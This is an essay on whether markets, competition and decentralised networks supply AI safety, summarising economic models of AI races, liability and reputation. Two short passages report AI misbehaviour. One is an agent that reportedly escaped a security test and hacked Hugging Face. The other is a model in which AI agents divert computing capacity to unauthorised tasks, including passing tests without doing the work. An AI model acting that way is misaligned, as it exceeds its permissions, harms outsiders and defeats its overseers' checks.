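# Whether markets and decentralised AI networks can supply AI safety

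## Three kinds of AI harm and the incentives to prevent them

An AI system is safe if it has a low chance of harming its user, other people or society at large. Private companies build most of the leading systems and decide how much to spend on testing them, fixing the faults they find and delaying release while they do so. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether competition leads these companies to make safer or less safe products. Others would rather hand much of the safety work to open networks that no company owns.

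Most of the vocabulary in this dispute comes from the economics of product safety. That field starts with who is harmed when a product fails, because a seller's reasons to protect its customers do not necessarily extend to other people.

### Who suffers the harm

The simplest case is harm to the buyer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, consulted the chatbot on Air Canada's website, which suggested that passengers could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare retroactively. Airline staff later refused the reduction. Moffatt claimed the difference between the two fares, 880 dollars, according to Khan's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* (2024). Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity and that the airline was not responsible for its errors. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and found that the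 airline owed its customer a duty of care, according to Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). Business Law Today puts the award at about 650 Canadian dollars. The sum was small, but the victim was a paying customer with a direct claim on the airline, and the company that deployed the chatbot bore the cost.

Developers seldom lose business as readily when their AI harms outsiders rather than customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery among existing misuses of AI-generated content, though systematic data on how common these harms are remain limited. A fraudster who uses a language model to write convincing messages may be a satisfied customer, while the people who lose their savings have no subscription to cancel. Outsiders can also be harmed unintentionally. In July 2026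 OpenAI admitted that one of its agents, an AI system that acts on its own, had escaped from a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models, according to *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026).

A shared catastrophe is a disaster that harms the public and every company, including the one that caused it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of an AI system with a faulty objective that somebody has built into critical infrastructure. Because the company would be harmed too, it has some reason to be careful. Askell and her co-authors, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, think that companies could still give such disasters too little weight.

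*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy of many small firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. The agents may divert part of that capacity to tasks the owners never authorised, such as passing a performance test without doing the work behind it. As agents divert more capacity across the economy, a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely. Each investor accounts for its own exposure to that loss but treats its probability as fixed, because one small firm hardly changes it. In the single-sector version, firms can therefore install more AI capacity than is good for people. A two-sector version can instead produce too little investment in one sector, so the neglected risk alone does not determine how much AI an economy should have.

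### Externalities, public goods and credence qualities

These harms are hard for a market to handle partly because they involve externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who are neither buyer nor seller. When a court buys software that predicts which defendants will reoffend, a bias in the software hurts defendants, who had no part in the purchase. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the concept to firms that keep the gains from deploying AI agents without checking the agents' work, while the risk spreads to everyone else.

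A public good is something that people cannot be kept from using and that one person's use does not diminish. Published safety research is the standard AI example. Once a company publishes a method for making models refuse dangerous requests, every rival can copy it without leaving less for others, but the company that did the research has paid for all of it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds good reason to suspect that exploratory safety research is in short supply, because its costs are fixed and upfront while many of its benefits spill over to others. Preventing a shared catastrophe is also a public good, since a company that lowers the risk lowers it for its competitors too.

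The third concept concerns what buyers can find out about a product. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives the examples of petrol, which a driver knows before filling the tank, clothes, which a shopper can inspect before paying, and wine, which a drinker learns about by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the idea of a credence quality, which the buyer cannot judge even after using the product. In car repair, for example, the owner may never know whether the old part needed replacing. Much of AI safety looks similar. Someone who has used a model for a year without incident cannot tell whether it was safe or whether a rare failure happened not to occur.

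Even the bill can be a credence quality. Companies that rent out language models commonly charge by the token, a small unit of text, and *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that providers have the opportunity and a significant financial incentive to overcharge. It adds that the market increasingly includes small providers with less reputation to lose. Such doubts can also hurt honest sellers. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), language models played both expert sellers and their clients, and no client approached an expert, even where clients could verify which treatment they had received. Simulated clients are weak evidence about human ones, but the result illustrates how distrust can prevent trade that would have benefited both sides.

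### What ordinarily makes products safe

Askell and her co-authors ask why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, do not generally compete by selling ever more dangerous drugs. The most plausible explanation, they argue, is that sellers in established industries already pay for much of the harm they do, because of three incentives. Customers who know how safe a product is will refuse a dangerous one or pay less for it. Liability law lets injured people recover their losses from the seller. Regulation bans or penalises the most dangerous options. Together these raise the minimum level of safety at which rivals can compete. They argue that competition erodes safety where these incentives are weak, and they give reasons to think each is weaker in AI.

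Customers cannot inspect a neural network any more than airline passengers can inspect flight software. Waiting to see which systems fail exposes them and everyone else to the failures, some of which may be irreversible. AI companies may not know how safe their own systems are either, and an overconfident company will spend too little on safety even if its customers would pay for more.

Liability law works less well when the harm reaches outsiders. Some harm is diffuse. If people gradually stop trusting what they read online, a court can't easily hold one company responsible for the loss. Other harm may be too large for any company or insurer to cover, or may fall on future generations, who cannot sue. Regulation is also difficult, because regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology and companies can often move to another country if one government is strict.

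This argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. The paper concedes that latecomers often do better, in which case there is less to gain from rushing. The argument also mostly treats companies as if they cared only about profit, an assumption its authors do not believe but adopt as a kind of worst case.

The paper also describes a world with very little law aimed at AI, and that has changed. Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), AI software counts as a product, and its maker can owe compensation for a defect even without being at fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write this into national law. The directive compensates only natural persons, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses or damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. An overpriced ticket like Moffatt's would fall outside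 it, as would an intrusion into another company's servers, although other laws may apply to both. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over reviving it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

### A test that nobody runs

An example with invented numbers shows how the incentives combine. A company about to release a model could first run a test that costs 10. The test would catch a fault whose expected losses (the size of a loss multiplied by its probability) are 6 for the company's customers and 30 for outsiders. The test is worthwhile for society because it prevents expected losses of 36 at a cost of 10.

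Even if customers understand exactly what the test does for them and pay the full 6 in higher prices, the test costs 10 and the company loses 4, so it skips the test. Better information for customers would not change this, because they already pay for the full benefit they receive. To cover the rest of the cost, they would have to care enough about strangers to pay another 4 on their behalf.

The choice reverses when the test becomes worth more to the company than it costs:

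| Change | Value of the test to the company | Cost of the test | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | Skip |
| Courts make the company bear 5 of the outsiders' 30 | 11 | 10 | Run |
| The same, but customers notice only half of their own benefit | 8 | 10 | Skip |
| A better method halves the cost of the test | 6 | 5 | Run |
| The company is liable for the whole 30, which is a one-in-a-hundred chance of a loss of 3,000, but it owns only 300 | 9 | 10 | Skip |

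The company has reason to run the test if it bears more than 4 of the outsiders' loss of 30, or a little over 13 percent. Under partial liability, companies will still skip some worthwhile tests. For example, a company with 11 at stake would skip a test that cost 20, even though it would prevent losses of 36. In the last row the company is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot fully pay for the harm it causes. Victims can recover at most 300 from it, which at odds of one in a hundred adds only 3 to the value of the test.

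The same calculation applies to a catastrophe that harms everyone, including the company. The company will run the test only if its own share of the loss of 30 exceeds 4. A regulator can make this calculation irrelevant by banning untested releases, provided it can tell a real test from a poor one. In a race, where the first company to release earns an extra reward, delay adds a further cost to the 10 for the test.

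### Competition and decentralisation

The example so far doesn't depend on competition, since a monopolist would skip the test too. Competition matters when a conscientious company wants to run the test anyway. If the company raises its price by 10 to cover the cost, its customers get only 6 worth of protection in return, and a competitor that skipped the test can offer them a better deal. A monopolist with comfortable profits could absorb the difference more easily.

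Competition can also improve safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the chatbot makes mistakes, the agencies lose reputation or face penalties. An agency with fewer costly mistakes can win sales from the others, so competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit. The supplier may spend too little, because the fees it negotiates do not capture the full value of a safer model. The analysis leaves out catastrophes and covers only errors that cost the deploying firm money, so it applies well to the Air Canada case but poorly to fraud against strangers.

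Decentralisation differs from competition, in which many sellers pursue the same buyers. A decentralised system has no central owner. In a decentralised AI network, independent parties supply computing, models or tests, and a shared protocol pays them, usually in a digital token. Five companies can compete fiercely while each tightly controls its own model, and a network without an owner could dominate its market with no serious rival.

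People sometimes treat an argument for competition between companies as an argument for ownerless networks, or the reverse. Bengio and colleagues warn that when a few models underlie applications in health care, finance and education, a fault in one model can spread through all the applications that depend on it. Ten companies with ten different models would reduce that risk, but an ownerless network in which everyone ran copies of the same model would not. Bengio and colleagues also note that even separate models may share weaknesses, because systems developed by different teams can come to process information in similar ways. For legal responsibility, ownership matters more than the number of competitors. An injured outsider can sue a company however many competitors it has, but may find nobody obvious to sue in a network that no one owns.

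Theory does not show whether central control is generally safer either. In an extension of his model, Pinter puts the AI agents of many firms under one controller. This controller has a reason to divert less capacity, because it takes account of the shared losses that its choices make more likely, which small separate agents ignore. But it also recognises that diverting capacity lowers the wages its firms pay, which gives it a reason to divert more. The net effect can go either way. Pinter's controller is an AI system with its own aims, so the result applies only loosely to human owners.

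### Where the three positions part

Some people argue that competition undersupplies safety because rival companies cut corners when much of the harm falls on people who are not their customers and delay could lose them their lead. Others argue that safety can be sold because buyers will pay for it and a company with a good reputation has too much to lose by neglecting it. Supporters of decentralised networks argue that many independent contributors, paid to work in the open, can produce safety better than a few large companies can.

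Much of this disagreement is about facts. The first question is whether buyers, or inspectors acting for them, can tell a safe system from an unsafe one. If they can, sellers can charge more for safer systems and a network can pay for work that really improves safety; otherwise, markets and networks will both reward whatever looks safe. The second is who pays for harm, and in particular whether courts, insurers or regulators can charge sellers for enough of outsiders' losses to change how sellers behave. The third is whether competition mainly leads companies to outdo one another on a quality that customers value, as Tsoy's travel agencies do, or mainly puts a company that stops to run safety tests at a disadvantage.

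## The case that competition undersupplies safety

The company in the example above skipped a worthwhile test because most of the benefit would have gone to outsiders, who often include rival companies. Published safety research is a public good, so each company has a reason to leave the work to others. A company in a race can also lose its lead by spending time on safety. Pessimists about competition base their case on these two problems, which can occur together or separately.

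### Who pays for shared protection

Suppose a method for detecting deception by AI models would cost $10 million to develop and would save each of five equal companies $4 million in accidents. Together they would save $20 million, so the research would be worthwhile for the industry even without counting the benefit to the public. But no company would spend $10 million to save $4 million, and each would rather wait for another to publish. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives this free-riding as a reason markets may supply too little AI safety.

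A more concentrated industry could do better here. If one company had most of the customers and stood to save 12, it would fund the research itself, and the others would benefit for free. Some safety work also avoids the problem because it improves the product. Customers will pay for a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, so a company may develop one, but it then has a commercial reason to keep the method secret. Blomquist and colleagues add that when safety advances also improve capabilities, sharing them can conflict with limiting the spread of capabilities that have military uses.

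The severity of the shortfall depends on how participants' efforts combine. The economist Scott Barrett classified global public goods on this basis in *Why Cooperate?*, and AI Impacts (2016), a research group, applied his classification to advanced AI. Suppose three companies put 2, 5 and 9 units of effort into safety. If protection depends on the best effort, it is 9, and the other two companies could stop their safety work without reducing it. If protection depends on total effort, it is 16, and every unit counts equally. If it depends on the weakest participant, it is only 2, and 7 of the units from the company that put in 9 add nothing.

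| Protection depends on | Barrett's examples | A comparable AI problem |
|---|---|---|
| The best single effort | Asteroid defence, knowledge | Discovering how to give an AI system the goals its developers intend |
| The total effort | Climate change mitigation | Fraud and fake content, to which many companies' models each add a little |
| The weakest participant | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | Keeping a model that could help build a biological weapon away from criminals |
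| Everyone holding back | Nuclear non-proliferation | Not racing to build the most powerful system |

AI Impacts classes technical safety research as a best-effort good, but it was considering a future in which governments lead AI development. The total-effort and weakest-participant entries for AI are based on analogy. For example, a criminal who wants a dangerous model needs only one careless supplier, just as a smuggler of nuclear material needs only one badly guarded store.

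An additional competitor can reduce some risks and increase others. Another laboratory may find a better safety method, which others can use if it publishes. But it may also be careless, which puts everyone at risk when safety depends on the weakest participant. Both effects can apply to the same danger: one company may discover how to control a powerful system, but everyone stays exposed until every company that builds such systems adopts the method.

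Barrett considers best-effort goods, which a single participant's effort can supply, the easiest to provide because at least one participant often gains enough to act alone. Restraint is harder because each participant gains by abandoning it. AI Impacts expected a substantial attempt to solve the technical problems as long as nobody was racing.

### Winning by cutting corners

Companies in an AI race win by releasing models early, unlike Tsoy's travel agencies, which win sales by making fewer mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a model for additional testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

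*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

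If the winning team succeeds, it gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the teams' "enmity". If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. At e = 0 teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is no better for them than a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε gains and loses as follows:

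- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the expected gain is εes/μ.
- If it wins, its project is now more likely to fail by ε. It wins with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n.

Teams stop reducing safety when the gain from reducing it further equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. More teams mean less safety because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. A team's chance of winning falls from one in two with two teams to one in ten with ten, while the advantage it gains by reducing safety stays the same.

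The outcome changes if every team's capability is public. The most capable team wins, but only by keeping its safety low enough that the runner-up has no reason to cut its own safety to overtake it. That level equals the leader's capability lead divided by the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

With μ set to 1, so that the greatest possible capability is worth as much in the race as dropping every precaution, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

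| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Additional teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With μ at 10 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is about 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field.

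The danger in this model comes largely from the gap between winning and losing, so narrowing the gap should help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) lets the teams promise to donate part of any enormous profit to good causes. If they pledge half and regard a donation as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity is multiplied by 0.625, and the leader with a lead of 0.3 now chooses a safety of 0.48. Under some conditions, a suitable pledge produces complete safety and leaves every firm better off. But in the paper's design, the pledge takes effect only when every competitor has signed, and the signatories must trust the winner to keep its promise when it may be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

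### More firms, and why they keep racing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, whereas Armstrong and colleagues treat capability as a matter of luck. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In this model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

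They also find that each firm can expect to gain from someone achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected payoff is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

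As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that AGI is worth 80 to the firm that builds it, that a catastrophe means a loss of 100 for every firm, and that the two outcomes are equally likely. Even the winner then expects to lose 10, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if nine firms are already racing, a tenth that stays out expects to lose 50. If it joins without changing the odds of catastrophe, it has a one-in-ten chance of being the winner, which is worth 4, so its expected loss falls to 46. The firm therefore does better by joining, even though it would prefer that there were no race.

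Bueno de Mesquita suggests that AI firms may support common rules because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. This could help explain why executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions to build it. They could also be trying to keep out smaller competitors, and the model offers no way to tell the two motives apart.

Cutting AI firms' resources would not necessarily make them safer. In the model, more resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but they reduce risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because each firm can then pay for both speed and safety. Above that number, firms spend the extra money in ways that increase risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments or a cautious public project can all help in some circumstances.

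### Gan's three laboratories

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much each cause of a race contributes to it. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each decide how much of their computing capacity to devote to making models more capable, put 5 percent into safety research, and use the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any one of them wipes out the value of all three.

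Slower development lets safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives, but it also exposes the world to each dangerous model for longer. In Gan's main scenario, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay makes catastrophe less likely.

Gan's analysis centres on what it calls a hurdle, the smallest reduction in cumulative hazard for which a laboratory would accept one more month of delay. The hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe, and the cumulative hazard is its sum over the takeoff period. A hurdle of 1 percent means that the extra month must lower the cumulative hazard by at least 0.01. Gan builds up the hurdle for a racing laboratory in three steps.

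1. **Discounting adds 0.25 percent.** Profits that arrive a month later are worth slightly less. If a common rule set one pace for all three laboratories so as to maximise their combined value, this would be the whole hurdle.
2. **The part of the hazard that a laboratory ignores adds 0.50 percent.** When one laboratory slows down, it protects all three, but it counts only its own third of that protection and bears the delay alone. The hurdle therefore triples to 0.75 percent.
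3. **The contest for first place adds 7.5 percent.** An earlier arrival improves a laboratory's chance of commercial leadership, a prize that makes up half of the industry's final value. A one-year head start over two level rivals raises the chance of winning from 33 to 55 percent. Under a common rule everyone arrives together, so nobody gains this advantage.

The total is about 8.3 percent, or 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. In symbols it is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of laboratories, r the monthly discount rate, κ the value of a head start in the contest and π the prize's share of industry value. Gan's main results are:

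| Arrangement | Computing capacity for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Some of the figures in this table are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes the inputs as a scenario, not estimates of the real risk. He also set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would choose to spend half of their computing capacity on capability research. The calculation therefore can't show that the real contest is this strong, but it does show that if the danger were this great, discounting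 and ignored hazard alone could not explain such a fast race.

The share of the added risk that Gan attributes to the contest depends on which cause he removes first. Removing the contest first eliminates 91 percent of the difference in risk between the race and the common rule. The contest accounts for only 39 percent if he first makes each laboratory account for the full risk of its own research, and the average of the two is 65 percent. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers that chance to 3.8 percent and the contest's average share falls to 44 percent.

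The case for delay also depends on safety researchers using the time well. If safety knowledge did not grow, a longer takeoff would only add exposure to risk, and laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. And 69 months isn't the best pace for society, because the common rule maximises the laboratories' combined value and leaves out both what consumers would gain from earlier AI and what the public would lose in a catastrophe.

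In Gan's model, too, adding laboratories speeds up the race. Each newcomer adds its own computing capacity, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool. With two laboratories, each devotes 11 percent of its capacity to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four, the figures are 95 and 81 percent. If each additional laboratory also adds its own hazard, individual laboratories may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one laboratory to five.

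One conscientious laboratory cannot do much about this. When it slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of capacity. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction 27 percent as large as the common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a firm that can credibly commit to caution, since competitors in their model respond by slowing down. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by easing off if the prize is large compared with the rest of a laboratory's value, and by speeding up if the prize is small.

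Spending more on safety helps less than one might expect. If every laboratory raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 53.6 percent, because the laboratories feel safer and put 75 percent of their capacity into capability research. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1 percent. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits, to leave the race as fast as before.

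### Could open publication end the race?

A common rule needs someone to enforce it. Gan finds one other arrangement that slows the laboratories to the same pace. If each laboratory immediately published all its discoveries about capabilities, they would all share the same frontier and none could get ahead, so the contest would end.

Publication also corrects for the danger that each laboratory ignores. A laboratory that races alone gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the danger it adds. If the three laboratories share their frontier, one laboratory's extra research brings everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as if all three had done the same. It therefore weighs a third of the danger against a third of the time saved, which is the same balance as under a common rule. Free-riding would hold back shared capability research as it does shared safety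 research, and in this model that makes everyone safer.

Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short of this ideal. Developers publish after a lag, which gives them a head start. They keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan's model leaves out. The model also leaves out criminals, because Gan treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, not as deliberate misuse. A laboratory that releases a finished AI model but keeps back what it learned in building it does not meet this ideal.

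The result therefore supports the case for open networks, but only if every competitor publishes everything immediately. Nothing in the model makes a laboratory publish when it could gain by holding something back.

### When danger makes rivals cautious

In the models so far, each firm chooses a pace or a level of safety once, but real companies watch one another and adjust. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed, and find that purely self-interested firms sometimes restrain themselves.

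Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm developing at full speed. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the level of capability that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it generally becomes more likely the farther the firm goes. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

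What they do depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as unattractive as it really is. To take values that Fudenberg and Koh use in one example, suppose that a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit at a rate of 2, that its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and that safety advances at half of full speed. There are then three regions:

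- **Effective hazard below 0.5: racing only.** Racing pays both firms better than pacing, so neither has a reason to hold back for long.
- **Between 0.5 and 1: either outcome is stable.** Both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that slows down alone may only lose its lead. In an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then races again earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit rate, against 0.3448 if it races from the start.
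- **Above 1: pacing survives and constant racing does not.** Disaster is now so likely that a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

The cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 are what a firm gains by racing instead of pacing, which increases its speed by half of full speed. If both firms speed up, each firm's profit grows at a rate of 1 (2 minus 1), so each gains 0.5. If only one speeds up, its profit grows at a rate of 2, so it gains 1. Between the cutoffs, the danger outweighs the gain from speeding up together but not the gain from speeding up alone. Firms can sustain restraint there by pacing as long as both have done so and threatening to race forever once either races.

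The threat works only if firms can see a departure from pacing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between developing a model internally and deploying it publicly. If the lag is six months, a firm that secretly races can gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival finds out. At low risk, pacing fails whatever the lag. At intermediate risk, it lasts only if the lag is short enough, and at high risk it can last however long the lag is. Independent evaluators who work inside a company, such as staff of the testing organisation METR, could in effect shorten the lag by reporting internal progress.

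Armstrong and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, disaster was more likely when teams knew one another's capabilities. The results differ because firms that compete only once have a reason to cut corners on safety when they learn a rival is close behind, whereas firms that can respond to each other over time can use the same information to check that the other is still cooperating. AI companies release model after model and follow one another's releases closely, so the repeated version seems closer to their situation, at least until one of them expects the next system to decide the race permanently.

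Even so, the firms in this model respond only to the danger to their own profits, so a risk too small to restrain them may still be much too large for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would restrain themselves more readily if they counted any of society's losses. Their model also includes only two firms, and it assumes that safety knowledge advances at the same rate whatever the firms do.

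Competition can lead firms to release AI systems too early, but danger can also make competing firms too cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose between releasing a new AI system now and testing it privately first. The first to release wins a larger market share. If this advantage is big enough, both may release early even though they would earn more together by waiting. But a release also shows whether the technology is safe, and if the two systems are similar, the other firm learns this without taking the risk. When private testing is poor, each firm may therefore wait for the other to release, and fewer firms release than would maximise their joint profit.

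In Choi and colleagues' model, the two firms move from releasing too early to waiting too long as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe. When the risk is higher still, neither firm releases early, which is also what they would choose if they coordinated. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after the first period and prevent any further harm. This assumption is reasonable for a faulty chatbot but much less so for a system that has escaped its developer's control.

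### People playing the race

All of this is theory, and few experiments have tested it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a simplified race between participants matched in 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised that player's risk of a setback at the end. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

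The risk of a setback rose with the proportion of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Only the winner, or both players in a tie, faced this risk. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which AI models played the same kind of game, a winner who suffered the setback lost the prize and everything earned during the race.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People facing a maximum risk of 90 percent did not choose the unsafe option significantly less often than people facing 60 percent. A separate measure of each person's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

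The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and the clearest was imitation. In their fullest analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high when the opponent had just made one. People who were behind also tended to choose the unsafe option more often than people who were ahead. The evidence for this second pattern is weaker, because the main estimate for race position was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

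The imitation fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, where each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. But the researchers found both patterns after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them. Because every participant faced exactly one rival, with no comparison group playing alone or against several, the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less safe. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas pessimists worry most about companies that put other people at risk.

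## The case that safety can be sold

A company competing to lead in AI also has customers who pay monthly and can leave. Optimists about markets argue that the risk of losing them gives the company a reason to provide safety.

### Reputation as a bond

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a seller would keep its promises about quality if no court could enforce them. In their model, buyers can judge a product only after paying for it, and they tell one another what they find. A firm that cheats one customer therefore loses all of them by the next round of purchases and cannot start again in the same industry under another name.

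Klein and Leffler show that this isn't enough to keep sellers honest. Under perfect competition, the price only just covers the cost of a good product. An honest seller then earns no more than it could in another business, so it loses nothing if its customers leave, while selling a cheap product at the price of a good one brings a quick profit. Buyers foresee this and will pay only for the lowest quality, which they can check, so nobody makes the better product, even though buyers would have paid what it costs.

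To keep sellers from cheating, the price must be high enough to earn them extra profit for as long as buyers trust them. This reputation premium works as a bond, which a seller forfeits if buyers catch it cheating. Klein and Leffler quote Adam Smith, who noticed that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than many workmen of equal or greater skill because customers trusted them with precious metals.

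A simplified version of the model, in which the seller's output stays fixed, shows how large the premium must be. Suppose that the seller earns a premium of p a year while buyers trust it and could save s a year by cheating. The interest rate is r, and each year's profit arrives at the end of the year. An honest seller collects p every year for ever, which is worth p/r today. A seller that cheats collects p + s once, worth (p + s)/(1 + r) today, and then loses its customers. Honesty pays at least as well when

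p/r ≥ (p + s)/(1 + r), which simplifies to p ≥ rs.

An AI company that could save $100 million a year by skipping safety work needs a premium of only $10 million a year to keep it from doing so, at an interest rate of 10 percent. This is the optimists' best case, in which faults come to light quickly. For example, a chatbot that invents a refund policy angers a customer within days, and the company that sold it soon hears from the business that deployed it.

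Klein and Leffler argue that new firms attracted by the extra profit need not drive the price back down. They can instead compete the profit away by spending on things that are valuable only while a firm keeps its customers, such as a brand and the advertising behind it. A firm that cheats loses what it spent on them, so they serve as the bond. The cost of training a large AI model may partly play the same role, since a developer that loses its customers would struggle to recover it.

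### When buyers are slow to find out

The arithmetic gets worse if buyers take T years to discover the cheating. The seller now collects p + s for T years, which is worth (p + s)(1 − (1 + r)^−T)/r today. Setting this against the honest seller's p/r gives a new condition:

p ≥ ((1 + r)^T − 1)s.

The table shows the premium that a seller needs, as a multiple of what it could save each year by cheating.

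| Years before discovery | Interest rate of 10% | Interest rate of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 8.31 |

The right-hand column also fits a company that borrows at 10 percent but has a 12 percent chance each year of going out of business for unrelated reasons. Such a company cares less about future sales, so keeping it honest takes a larger premium. Much the same is true of a company that expects the AI race to be over in a few years.

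Buyers have to pay for both the safety work and the premium, which together come to (1 + r)^T times the cost of the work, where r is the annual rate and T is the number of years buyers take to detect cheating. At 10 percent, they pay $110 million for $100 million of safety work if detection takes one year, and $259 million if it takes ten. If detection takes long enough, they will prefer the cheap product.

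Many AI failures come to light by chance rather than on a schedule. If cheating has a probability d of being discovered each year, the same reasoning gives p ≥ rs/d. At 10 percent interest, a one-in-ten chance of discovery requires a premium as large as the saving itself, and a one-in-a-hundred chance requires one ten times as large. Reputation is therefore weakest against rare failures, which include the worst ones.

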